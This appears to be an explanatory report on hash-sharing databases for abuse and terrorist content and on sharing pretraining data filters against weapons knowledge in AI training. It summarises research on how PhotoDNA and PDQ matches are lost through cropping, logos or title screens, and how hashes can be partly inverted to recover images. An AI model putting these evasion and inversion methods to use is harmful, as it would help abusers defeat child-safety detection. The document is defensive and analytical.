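# Hash-sharing databases for abuse and terrorist content as precedents for sharing AI hazard filters

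## How platforms share detection without sharing the content

Hash-sharing databases store short digital fingerprints of files already identified as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or terrorist propaganda, so that online platforms can recognise copies. A fingerprint, or hash, is a string of numbers computed from a file. One company can give the hash to another without handing over the file, and the recipient can then check its own uploads for matches. Developers of large AI models now face a related problem in keeping knowledge about weapons out of their training text. Those who have described their filters built them separately. Sharing a filter could save other developers that work, but it might also show them where the dangerous text is.

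Platforms share hashes of abuse images because they cannot legally share the images themselves. US federal statutes criminalise producing, distributing, soliciting and possessing such images, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022). A platform that finds one must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but may not send it to another platform as a warning, since the sender would be distributing it and the receiver would possess it. Other platforms still need a way to recognise the image, because the same images circulate for years. Title 18, §2258C of the U.S. Code allows NCMEC to give companies hash values and other identifiers, but not the images. Companies may use these identifiers only to stop the online sexual exploitation of children.

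### Hashes and matches

The older and simpler kind of fingerprint is the cryptographic hash. MD5 and SHA-1, which the abuse lists still use, turn a file of any size into a string of fixed length, 128 bits for MD5 and 160 for SHA-1. Identical files always give the same string, but changing one character of a text or one pixel of an image gives a completely different one. For example, the MD5 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 9e107d9d without a full stop and e4d909c2 with one. Matching hashes are therefore good evidence that two files are identical, but they are nearly useless against someone who resizes a picture or saves it in another format.

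A perceptual hash is a string computed from the characteristics of an image or video, so it stays nearly the same when somebody resizes, recompresses or slightly edits the file. The best-known example is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft donated to NCMEC in December 2009 (Microsoft, 2009). Microsoft Research created it, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed it further. Farid's *Lessons learned from two decades of combatting CSAM*, an essay in the 2021 annual report of a British child-protection body, dates the start of this collaboration to 2008, by which time an industry coalition founded to fight child sexual abuse material had failed to find or agree on any workable tool.

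Two perceptual hashes of the same picture need not coincide exactly, so software measures how far apart they are. Where the hash is a string of bits, the usual measure is the number of positions at which two strings differ. Write h(x) for the hash of a new upload x, d for the distance, and L for the hash list, the collection of hashes of known prohibited items. The upload matches if L contains an entry ℓ such that

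d(h(x), ℓ) ≤ t

where t, the match threshold, is the largest distance that still counts as a match. A cryptographic hash makes sense only with t = 0. Suppose instead that a company uses a perceptual hash of 64 bits and sets t at 5. Its system catches a copy whose hash differs from the listed one in three positions and misses a copy that differs in nine. Raising t to 10 would catch both, at the price of also flagging more pictures that merely resemble something on the list.

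A false match is a match between two items that are not copies of each other, and a lower threshold makes it rarer. Changing the threshold does not help with a wrong entry, which is the hash of an item that should not be on the list. If that item is a lawful picture, the software correctly finds copies of it for every company that uses the list.

### Who keeps the lists and who queries them

Two child-protection bodies keep hash lists that companies use widely. NCMEC, founded in the United States in 1984, is a private nonprofit that receives government funding. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) describes its purpose as finding missing children and combating online child sexual exploitation. NCMEC receives companies' reports and shares hash lists. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), founded in Britain in 1996, assesses suspected CSAM and supplies its members with hashes of what it judges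 criminal. The IWF says this lets members identify known imagery without having to view it. The World Childhood Foundation's *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform* describes a service that gives companies free access to hashes from NCMEC, the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the hash-sharing database that the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) now runs. Google published their joint statement as *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*. The database began operating the following spring, according to Google's *Update on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*. The same four companies formed GIFCT on 26 June 2017, and in 2019 they announced that it would become an independent nonprofit. Its mission is to prevent terrorists and violent extremists from exploiting digital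 platforms.

Criminal law is less of a reason for GIFCT's members to exchange hashes instead of files. The United States has no general ban on possessing terrorist propaganda, and scholars and journalists keep archives of it. The founders' announcement emphasised privacy and each company's freedom to decide. It said that the companies would share no personal information and that a match would lead to a review under the company's own policies, not automatic removal. GIFCT's *What is the hash-sharing database?* (2022) adds that the organisation stores no source material and that nobody can easily reverse engineer a hash to recreate the content. Recovering some of the original content from its hash is called inversion. Its difficulty depends on the hash function and can be determined only by testing.

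The companies that query the lists include more than the large social networks. The IWF's *Hash List "could be game-changer" in the global fight* mentions image search, file storage, web hosting, filtering services, chat services and data centres. US law requires such companies to report the abuse material they find, but not to look for it. The tools are fairly easy to obtain. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a guide to child-safety measures for platforms, mentions that Microsoft makes PhotoDNA available to qualified organisations and that Meta released its own perceptual hashes as open source. Even so, some companies don't use such tools, including some that developed their own. Apple built a perceptual hash called NeuralHash but dropped its plans to use it after critics objected.

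Law and encryption also limit where matching can happen. Voluntary scanning in the European Union depends on an exemption from privacy rules. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* reports that in July 2026 the Council of the EU announced the exemption's return until 3 April 2028, excluding certain end-to-end encrypted communications. A company carrying an end-to-end encrypted message cannot see its contents, so it cannot hash them.

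### The sharing problem in AI training

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns from an enormous body of text gathered mostly from the web. Some of that text concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer can train the finished model to refuse questions about these weapons, but the model usually retains the knowledge, and anyone able to modify the model can often make it accessible again. If the developer removes the text before pretraining, the model never learns it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks this filtering among the most durable defences for models whose weights anyone can download, but notes that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. The Frontier Model Forum, through which leading AI developers exchange safety information, also includes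 data filtering among the common measures in its technical report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

A hazard filter is any list, rule or classifier that a developer uses to keep weapons-relevant text out of training data. A classifier is a trained model that scores new content for some property, such as relevance to weapons, without comparing it to a known copy. The developer discards documents that score above a chosen cut-off.

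Running such a filter takes little computation. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, filtering used less than 1% of the training computation. Building a filter is more laborious, because somebody has to assemble examples of what it should catch. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on documents that experts had labelled. They drew the terms for a preliminary keyword list from 24,453 documents in WMDP, a research collection on weapons-related knowledge whose biology texts are open only to people who register. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous documents, and assembling a collection of those would probably demand scarcer expertise.

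For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on. They generated dangerous text for the tests by asking a version of the company's Claude model that complies with harmful requests to answer questions about weapons.

Each additional developer who wants the same protection must repeat this work or borrow the result. Some borrowing happens within companies. Goldman (2025) reports in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's weapons filters for an open-weight model it released in 2025. Secrecy hinders borrowing between companies. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman that developers avoid disclosing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright worries.

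*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, calls for shared pretraining filters against both CSAM and bioweapon protocols. It argues that such filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having this content in its training data. The second point is hard to dispute for CSAM but weaker for biology because, as the paper itself notes, some laboratory protocols are useful for both benign and harmful experiments. A developer that removes these protocols loses useful training data, and two developers may well disagree about which ones to remove.

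Filters may also not be "easy to share", because their components can expose or help locate the material they are meant to remove. A keyword list names the agents and techniques that specialists find worrying. The labelled examples are the text that the developer wants to suppress, or something close to it. A classifier contains no readable documents, but anyone who can run it over a public collection of web pages can use it to collect the highest-scoring ones. People who work with such material have been careful about what they release. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the dataset of filtered pretraining text. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) recounts that the makers of a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge removed sensitive items before release so that the test would not become a source of harmful information.

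### Known items and new ones

A hash list can also be used to search for content. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection runs a web crawler that uses PhotoDNA to detect abuse images across the internet, and someone with bad motives could in principle use a copied list the same way. That search would find only copies of items that an analyst or company had already catalogued, whereas a classifier can find documents that nobody has catalogued. This makes a classifier useful for filtering but also riskier to share.

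Farid and Microsoft targeted the redistribution of images already identified because, Farid writes, finding every possible form of CSAM was more ambitious and not technically feasible at the time. Platforms have since added classifiers, but the industry still treats hashing and classifiers as separate tools. The *Annual transparency report 2025* from the Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies that work on child safety, covers the adoption of hashing, the exchange of hashes and the use of classifiers under separate headings.

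A properly made hash entry records a decision about one particular item, and the software only has to determine whether a new file is a copy of it. If somebody complains, a person with lawful access to the original can review it. A classifier's score on a new document, by contrast, is a guess based on other examples, and no one may ever have read the document. The guess is difficult because whether a text counts as harmful depends on its context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering effective against some capabilities but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists much the same difficulties, including the number of languages on the web.

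AI developers cannot just fall back on hash lists, the easier tool, because the same weapons knowledge can be written in many ways. The harm of an abuse image lies in that particular recording, and a slightly altered copy still looks like the original. A laboratory protocol is harmful because of what it teaches, which stays the same even if someone rewrites the text completely. A hash list could remove every known copy of the protocol from a training set and still miss a translation.

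## Making a fingerprint that recognises altered copies

A perceptual hash has to stay similar when people edit a picture as they share it, but still distinguish that picture from others. Farid (2021), in a letter to the Berlin organisation HateAid, lists five properties that a hash should have. Different pictures should give different hashes, altered copies of a picture should give similar ones, and the same file should always give the same one. Hashes should also take little computation to produce and compare, and nobody should be able to rebuild a picture from its hash. According to Farid, no existing type of hash has all five properties. Designers mostly have to trade distinctiveness against tolerance of edits.

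### PhotoDNA

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full design, so outsiders know it from short descriptions by its developers and from leaked code. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructs the main steps. The software converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels. It then divides the picture into 36 square cells, six across and six down, each six pixels wide and overlapping its neighbours by two pixels. In each cell it measures the gradient, or how steeply brightness changes, between neighbouring pixels. It adds these gradients into four totals, one each for brightness rising to the right, falling to the right, rising downwards and falling downwards. The four totals from each of the 36 cells form a hash of 144 numbers, none of which can exceed 255.

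Most ordinary edits affect only what these steps throw away. Shrinking the picture removes fine detail, which is mostly what compression damages. Gradients record differences between pixels, so lightening the whole picture slightly barely changes them. Colour hardly matters either. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs are identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. That function uses only the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so it treats a pure red pixel and an equally strong blue one the same.

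To compare two hashes a and b, researchers usually calculate the Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to 144 dimensions:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²]

Identical hashes have a distance of 0, and the largest value the formula allows is 3,060. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that Microsoft has disclosed neither the distance measure nor the match threshold it uses. Researchers therefore chose the thresholds below themselves.

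### A worked example

Four invented pictures of 16 pixels each illustrate the method. Each number is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white.

```
Original           Brightened         Shifted            Unrelated
 20  70  70  70     22  77  77  77     70  70  70  70     90  90  90  90
 20  70 120 120     22  77 132 132     70 120 120 120     90  90  90  90
100 100 120  70    110 110 132  77    100 120  70  70     90  90 110  60
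 50  50 120  70     55  55 132  77     50 120  70  70     65  65 110  60
```

The brightened copy is 10% lighter than the original. The shifted copy has lost its leftmost column, and its last column appears twice to fill the gap.

A simplified version of PhotoDNA splits each picture into four cells of two by two pixels. For each cell it calculates two numbers, the right column's total minus the left column's and the bottom row's total minus the top row's. In the original's upper left cell, the right column adds up to 140 and the left to 40, so the first number is 100. Both rows add up to 90, so the second is 0. The numbers from all four cells, listed from upper left to lower right, form a hash of eight numbers.

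| Picture | Hash | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (100, 0, 0, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0) | 0 |
| Brightened | (110, 0, 0, 110, 0, −110, −110, 0) | 20 |
| Shifted | (50, 50, 0, 100, 90, −50, 0, 0) | 160 |
| Unrelated | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −50, −100, 0) | 150 |

With the match threshold at 10, the program misses both copies. At 50, it catches only the brightened copy. It needs a threshold of 160 to catch the shifted copy, but then it also reports the unrelated picture, so no threshold gets all three right. Cropping a quarter of a picture's width is a drastic edit, but PhotoDNA has the same trouble with much smaller crops, because the cells stay in place while the contents move across their borders.

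### PDQ

Facebook, now Meta, released its own image hash, PDQ, as open source in August 2019. Anyone can read and test the code, whereas PhotoDNA users must first sign a licence. PDQ draws heavily on an older public algorithm called pHash, according to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). Of the 57 companies that answered the Tech Coalition's survey for 2025, 37 used PhotoDNA and 13 used PDQ.

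A version of PDQ written in the programming language Go, documented on pkg.go.dev, shrinks the picture, converts it to greyscale and smooths it down to 64 by 64 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad to fine. It keeps the 256 broadest patterns and finds the median of their strengths. Each pattern stronger than the median becomes a 1 and each of the others a 0, which gives a 256-bit hash.

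The distance between two PDQ hashes is the number of bits that differ. Unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits on average. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a test of both Facebook algorithms, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) report that PDQ's developers consider a distance of 30 or less a confident match. The Go documentation has 31, but this makes almost no difference because a normal PDQ hash has as many ones as zeros, and two such hashes always differ in an even number of bits.

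PDQ hashes are also smaller than PhotoDNA's, at 32 bytes compared with 144, and a computer can count differing bits faster than it can calculate squares and roots. Searching a long list of perceptual hashes is still slower than searching a list of cryptographic ones, because two perceptual hashes may differ in their first few bits and still match. With cryptographic hashes, the software can discard almost every entry after reading those bits.

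### What ordinary editing does to a match

Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, a difficult set because so many of them look alike. He reduced the photographs to 400 pixels on the longer side and made edited copies by resaving them as JPEGs of various qualities, resizing them, or cropping a few rows and columns of pixels from the top and left. The table gives the percentage of edited copies that PhotoDNA recognised at different thresholds. Its last column gives the percentage of photographs that matched a different photograph.

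| Threshold | JPEG, quality 30 | 4 pixels cropped | 9 pixels cropped | 19 pixels cropped | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.45 | 46.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 98.7 | 96.25 | 16.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 175 | 99.55 | 98.6 | 55.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 225 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 96.15 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 38.35 | 0.6 |

Even heavy compression hardly affects matching at a threshold of 150, and resizing gave nearly the same results. Cropping has a large effect: at any threshold that avoided false matches, PhotoDNA recognised at most one of the 2,000 copies that had lost 19 pixels out of 400, a change a person would hardly notice.

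PhotoDNA seems to recognise cropped copies much more often when the crop removes a smaller share of the picture. Steinebach also edited 40,000 photographs, most of them 640 pixels long, from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. By his counts, PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150 recognised about 87% of the copies with nine pixels cropped, compared with 16% of the smaller cheerleader pictures. He considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise but expects that a service checking billions of images may need a lower one. The version he tested could not recognise mirrored or rotated pictures. In 2023, Microsoft announced an update to address this.

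Dalins and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Australian Federal Police, tested PDQ on 225,887 real abuse images from ten police investigations. When they converted the images to another file format, 99.96% had hashes within a distance of 30 of the original, and nearly 95% kept exactly the same hash. Adding short text to a corner usually changed the hash by less than 20. PDQ recognised almost all images reduced to 256 pixels but did poorly on those reduced to 32.

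It did worse on copies with a solid police logo a quarter as wide as the image's shorter side, and slightly more than half of them fell outside the threshold. Cropping away less than 5% of an image was also enough to lose the match. Cropping about 20%, or rotating the image by more than a few degrees, produced distances close to those between unrelated pictures.

PDQ's software can compute extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of each picture. Even with these, the closest hash to a cropped copy was about 57 bits away on average. Dalins and colleagues would have needed a threshold near 60 to catch such copies, which would have meant more false matches and slower searches. Farid suggests a simpler remedy in his letter. When a moderator finds an altered copy that the software missed, the company adds its hash to the list, and over time the list comes to include most of the versions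 in circulation.

These figures apply to edits that people make for ordinary reasons. But Deryck and colleagues showed that someone trying to defeat PhotoDNA can do so with almost invisible changes.

### False matches at scale

An error rate that looks tiny in a laboratory can be unworkable on a large platform. Suppose users upload N pictures a day, the hash list has M entries, and any one comparison has a probability p of producing a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the expected number of false matches a day is

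E = N × M × p

A platform that checks a billion uploads a day against a database of a million entries makes 10¹⁵ comparisons a day. To expect no more than one false match a day, the chance of a false match in each comparison must be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵.

Published claims about PhotoDNA's accuracy vary widely. ITU's *PhotoDNA*, a short description on the website of the UN telecommunications agency, puts the likelihood of a false match at 1 in 10 billion. Farid has given an expected error rate of about 1 in 50 billion, and Steinebach mentions that NCMEC claims less than 1 in a trillion, which he thinks may rest partly on mathematical assumptions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the 1 in 50 billion figure, which the European Commission repeated in 2023, to a 2019 report in which Farid does not explain how he arrived at it. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had set the same figure as a requirement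 in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed.

The figure of 1 in 50 billion could be a rate per comparison or per uploaded picture. If it is per comparison, the platform in the example would get 20,000 false matches a day. If it is per picture, after checking that picture against the whole list, the platform would get one false match every 50 days. The 2008 requirement refers to misclassifying "an image", which suggests the rate per picture. The two readings differ by a factor of a million, the length of the list, so an accuracy claim is of little use to a company choosing a threshold unless it is clear which rate is meant.

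The acceptable error rate depends on what happens after a match. *PHASER*, an evaluation of perceptual hashes, cites earlier work that considers a false-match rate of 1% excessive for forensic examiners searching seized devices. Farid calls even 1 in 10,000 untenable for a major social network, where it would mean 100,000 wrongly flagged pictures per billion uploads. An AI developer filtering training data could tolerate that rate much more easily, since a false match would remove one harmless document and nobody would be accused.

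Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the largest of these tests for false matches. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and compared all of the roughly 20.5 billion pairs. They found one matching pair of clearly different pictures at a threshold of 150 and 32 such pairs at 175. Steinebach had seen no false matches below 200, but his 2,000 cheerleader photographs make only about two million pairs, so the results are compatible.

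At the lower threshold, one false match in 20.5 billion comparisons gives a p of roughly 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 50,000 false matches a day on the example platform. At the higher threshold, 32 false matches give a p of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1.6 million a day. A small forum with 10,000 uploads a day could use the same list at a threshold of 150 and expect one false match every two days. Companies that share a list can therefore set different thresholds.

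The estimates for the large platform are probably too high, because they assume that every upload and every list entry is a portrait. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no false matches in an equally large set of pictures without people. This result still falls far short of establishing a p of 10⁻¹⁵, because finding no false matches in 20.5 billion comparisons shows only that p is probably below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Supporting the lower figure would require comparing about 77 million different pictures with one another and finding no false match.

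The same study found much higher rates of missed matches than Steinebach did. Among the face photographs, the researchers identified 4,629 that they thought should match another picture in the set, and PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of these at a threshold of 150 and 17.8% at 175. They see this as contradicting the earlier finding of about 1%. But Steinebach made his copies by editing a single file, while the 4,629 also include separate photographs of someone in nearly the same pose. A hash list is meant to find copies, so missing a second photograph from the same session is a different kind of failure. The true miss rate for ordinary copies is probably closer to Steinebach's figure, except for cropped copies.

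### Where independence fails

The formula applies the same p to every comparison, as if the comparisons were independent. The expected total is correct even when they depend on each other, as long as p is the average over the pictures people actually upload and the entries actually on the list. But nobody knows this average, and both of the usual ways of estimating it rely on independence.

One way is to calculate p from the length of the hash, but this underestimates it because real pictures have features in common. Passport photographs, for example, all show a head and shoulders against a plain background, so certain bits tend to come out the same. Dalins and colleagues found biases of this kind in PDQ's bits, particularly for the abuse images. If the 256 bits of a PDQ hash were independent and random, two unrelated pictures would come within 30 bits of each other with a probability of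 about 10⁻³⁸, and no platform would ever see a false match. A PhotoDNA hash is 1,152 bits long, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that on faces it produces as many false matches as an ideal hash of about 34 bits at a threshold of 150, or 29 bits at 175.

The other way is to measure p on a test set and assume that it applies elsewhere. The difference between faces and other pictures shows how risky this is. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel chose portraits partly because abuse images often contain faces, but celebrity photographs are a narrow sample. They asked organisations with access to abuse material to help them test on it, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper.

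Dependence also makes false matches cluster, so a platform might go for months with hardly any and then have thousands in an afternoon. If a popular lawful picture resembles a list entry, every upload of it matches, perhaps a million times in one day. Lists can also contain several photographs from one series, so a single upload may match many entries. In the COCO collection, the closest pair of different photographs that Steinebach found, at a distance of 221, apparently came from one series, and the next closest pair showed giraffes that had moved their heads between shots.

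Pictures with almost no detail can cause false matches. A plain black or white rectangle has no gradients, so its PhotoDNA hash is 144 zeros, the same as for any other blank picture. If one got onto a list, every blank upload would match it. PDQ calculates a quality score with each hash, based on how much detail the picture has, so users can exclude images too uniform to identify.

### Video

The simplest way to hash a video is to hash its frames. Meta's vPDQ does this with PDQ and decides whether two videos match by the share of similar frames. Meta's other method, TMK+PDQF, summarises the whole video in one hash. It converts the video to 15 frames a second and computes a version of the PDQ hash for each frame, keeping the strengths of the wave patterns instead of reducing them to ones and zeros. It then averages these numbers over the video in several ways. The plain average takes up one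 kilobyte, and a set of averages that also reflect the order of events takes up 256 kilobytes. To save time, the software compares the plain averages first and compares the larger sets only if the similarity is high enough.

Dalins and colleagues tested TMK+PDQF on 3,366 videos from the same police investigations. It recognised every copy with a different file format, a lower bitrate or half the original dimensions. It also did well when the researchers cut five seconds from the beginning, except with very short videos. But when they added a five-second title screen at the start, most copies no longer matched, even though all the original footage was still there. Anyone who reposts a video with a short introduction could therefore prevent a match by accident.

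Companies also chose different methods. In the Tech Coalition's survey for 2025, 15 members used a video hash from the child-safety organisation Thorn, 12 used Google's CSAI Match and 10 used PhotoDNA for Video, while few had adopted TMK+PDQF. One kind of hash cannot be converted into another, because each discards different information about the video. A company using CSAI Match therefore cannot use a list of PhotoDNA hashes, even if it hosts the same videos. In an interview in the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Detecting CSA online*, Farid discusses the need for a universal standard.

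When there is no standard, someone who lawfully holds the videos can hash each of them in every format. The Tech Coalition set up a project to do this with NCMEC, Meta, Google and Thorn. By the end of 2025 it had hashed more than 784,000 videos from reports to NCMEC, 435,000 of them that year, so that companies with different systems could check uploads against the same collection. This works only because NCMEC keeps the originals. GIFCT stores no source material, so for a new hash format it would have to go back to the companies that submitted the hashes, which might no longer have the files.

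## Checking what a fingerprint reveals and whether it can be trusted

NCMEC may keep the original files, but the companies that use its lists hold only hashes, on the understanding that nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. Microsoft says a PhotoDNA hash "is not reversible" and so cannot be used to recreate an image. Its *PhotoDNA FAQ* gives customers the same assurance about the pictures they submit for checking. NCMEC has made a similar promise to teenagers through Take It Down, a service that lets people report sexual images taken of them before they turned 18. Software on the person's device hashes the pictures and sends NCMEC only the hashes. When Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) examined the service for *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, the help page said nobody could recreate a picture from its hash.

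GIFCT's statements about whether hashes can be reversed have varied. In March 2023 its technology director, Thorley (2023), in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, mentioned indications that AI systems could reverse some hashing algorithms. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) called hashes "extremely difficult to reverse-engineer". A year later, its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) said that nobody could reverse-engineer them to recreate the content. That report came out two months after researchers published evidence against this claim for PhotoDNA, one of the algorithms Thorley lists as in use. GIFCT's *FAQs* still say only that reverse-engineering hashes to recreate the content is not easy.

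What a hash reveals about its file depends on the algorithm. GIFCT's database has used MD5, PhotoDNA, Meta's image and video hashes, and a text hash called TLSH for manifestos in PDF form. An MD5 hash bears no resemblance to its file, so an attacker can only guess the file, hash the guess and compare. That won't recover an unknown photograph, but it can easily recover a single word, because a computer can hash a whole dictionary almost instantly. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA, has to preserve some information about the picture so that altered copies still match.

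### What inversion can recover

Nobody can recover an exact photograph from a perceptual hash, because the hash is too short. A greyscale thumbnail of 100 by 100 pixels takes up 80,000 bits and a PhotoDNA hash 1,152, so on average 2⁷⁸⁸⁴⁸ different thumbnails share each hash. Nearly all of them look like static, however, and an attacker can ignore those. The attacker wants a program that takes the hash and returns a plausible picture resembling the original. Where the hash lacks information about a detail, the program fills it in with what is typical of the pictures it was trained on.

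Anyone who knows the recipe can recover some of the invented 16-pixel picture in the previous section from its hash, (100, 0, 0, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0). The upper left quarter gets brighter towards the right and the upper right brighter towards the bottom, while the lower left gets darker towards the bottom and the lower right darker towards the right. The hash doesn't record how bright each quarter is overall. PhotoDNA records the same sort of information for 36 cells instead of four, which is enough for a crude outline of the picture.

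In *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), Athalye published reconstructions that showed rough body shapes and faces, which he described as "thumbnail-quality". He picked most of the examples by hand, but also included five chosen at random to show typical results. The reconstructions depended heavily on the pictures used to train the program. A version trained only on celebrity portraits tended to produce faces, while one trained on a large and varied collection worked on a wider range of pictures. The colours were guesses, since PhotoDNA discards colour. Some of the detail in a convincing reconstruction may therefore be invented.

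Athalye cites an earlier study, carried out in 2019 by Nadeem and colleagues with Microsoft, which found that machine-learning programs could not reliably classify pictures from their PhotoDNA hashes. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later success in redrawing pictures from their hashes, because classification is a different task. Apple's NeuralHash revealed more under classification, even though its hashes are only 96 bits long. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite work in which a program identified the right category for up to 52% of hashes in some categories.

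Using celebrity portraits and cheap hardware, Hawkes and colleagues partly inverted four hash functions, including PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and PDQ, which Take It Down uses. Their reconstructions show hair length, face shape and a little of the background, and they thought those from PhotoDNA looked best. They concluded that organisations should guard perceptual hashes almost as carefully as the images themselves.

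The example reconstructions that Hawkes and colleagues published are better evidence of leakage than their measurements, because a person may notice a likeness that PDQ misses. To score a reconstruction, they hashed it with PDQ and counted how many bits agreed with the original's hash. Reconstructions from PDQ hashes agreed on 54.8% of bits on average, and those from PhotoDNA hashes on 61.3%. Two unrelated pictures agree on about half their PDQ bits by chance, which weakens the paper's argument that even a score of about 50% means the attack correctly recovered half of the image's features. The best reconstruction from a PDQ hash scored 69.5%, which leaves 78 of the 256 bits different, far outside the usual match threshold of 30.

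In March 2026, Deryck and colleagues at Ghent University and KU Leuven released an analysis that largely settled whether PhotoDNA hashes reveal anything about the original images. They recovered the rough shapes of images from the hashes and concluded that this disproved the designer's claim of irreversibility. They worked from a full mathematical description of PhotoDNA, so their result does not depend on a program that tends to draw typical faces. CyberInsider, a trade publication, reports that they coordinated publication with Microsoft, which confirmed that at least some of the paper's attacks affect the version now in use. The public account does not list them.

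### Why one study found the hashes robust

The main evidence on the other side comes from Binghamton University. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from their PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash hashes. They tested handwritten digits, celebrity portraits and varied everyday photographs. Reconstruction failed on the everyday photographs. It partly worked on the digits and portraits, but only with PhotoDNA, and the original faces were still unrecognisable. The researchers concluded that the hashes protect privacy well enough.

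Madden and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker than Deryck and colleagues did. Their attacker is a service provider or other outsider who has collected hashes, may have few pictures to learn from, and can see the hash function's inputs and outputs but not how it works. They justified this last restriction by saying that the designs were proprietary, but the 2026 reconstruction of PhotoDNA removed that justification. Athalye's attacker did not know the design either, but had large collections of pictures to learn from.

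The studies also defined success differently. Madden and colleagues asked whether a viewer could recognise a face, while Athalye and the Ghent and Leuven team accepted rough shapes. They could all be right, because PhotoDNA hashes reveal the composition of a picture but usually not the identity of the person in it.

The stronger attacker seems the more realistic assumption for a stolen abuse list, because a thief would already know what kind of picture the list covers. Athalye found that reconstructions improve when the program has learned from similar pictures, and Madden and colleagues attribute their results to how varied the pictures are. Abuse images have more in common with one another than randomly chosen everyday photographs do, so the partial success on portraits is probably the better guide to what a thief could recover.

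Madden and colleagues also proposed a defence, which is to flip some of a hash's bits at random. Flipping 10% visibly spoiled their reconstructions, but it would also spoil matching. If software flips a random 10% of the bits each time it computes a PDQ hash, two hashes of the very same file will differ on average in

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 256 ≈ 46 bits,

which is already more than the usual threshold of 30. A company would have to raise its threshold and accept more false matches.

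Hash length involves a similar trade-off. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a review of ways to establish where media come from, suggests longer hashes as a possible protection against manipulated pictures. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that a longer hash necessarily reveals more about its picture. GIFCT also uses Meta's video hash, which can be about 1,800 times as long as a PhotoDNA hash. The inversion studies described here all used still images, so they offer little reassurance about video.

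How well an attacker can interfere with matching also depends on what the attacker knows. Madden and colleagues' attacker often evaded PhotoDNA but never forged a match, while Deryck and colleagues, who knew the design, could do both.

### Secrecy as a safeguard

Microsoft kept PhotoDNA's design confidential. According to Madden and colleagues, the company makes users sign non-disclosure agreements and has a third party vet each applicant for its cloud service. This secrecy gave some protection, because an attacker needs to hash many known pictures to train an inversion program, or know the design to calculate shapes directly. Someone who stole a list without the design or a way to hash pictures would have had 144 numbers per picture and little idea what they meant.

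Microsoft could not keep PhotoDNA secret while supplying it widely. Companies ran it on their own servers, and police forces used it inside forensic software, so working copies existed in many places. Hawkes and colleagues date the first likely description of the algorithm to 2014 and a leak of working software to 2021. Deryck and colleagues published a mathematical description in 2026.

Meanwhile, secrecy kept out people who might have checked the company's claims. Athalye thinks the closed design is probably why so few researchers had studied PhotoDNA. Companies had used it for about twelve years before he published his inversion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel want developers to publish their designs and testing procedures. But publication does not guarantee that anyone will look. Facebook released PDQ's code in 2019, and the first published inversion, by Hawkes and colleagues, appeared five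 years later.

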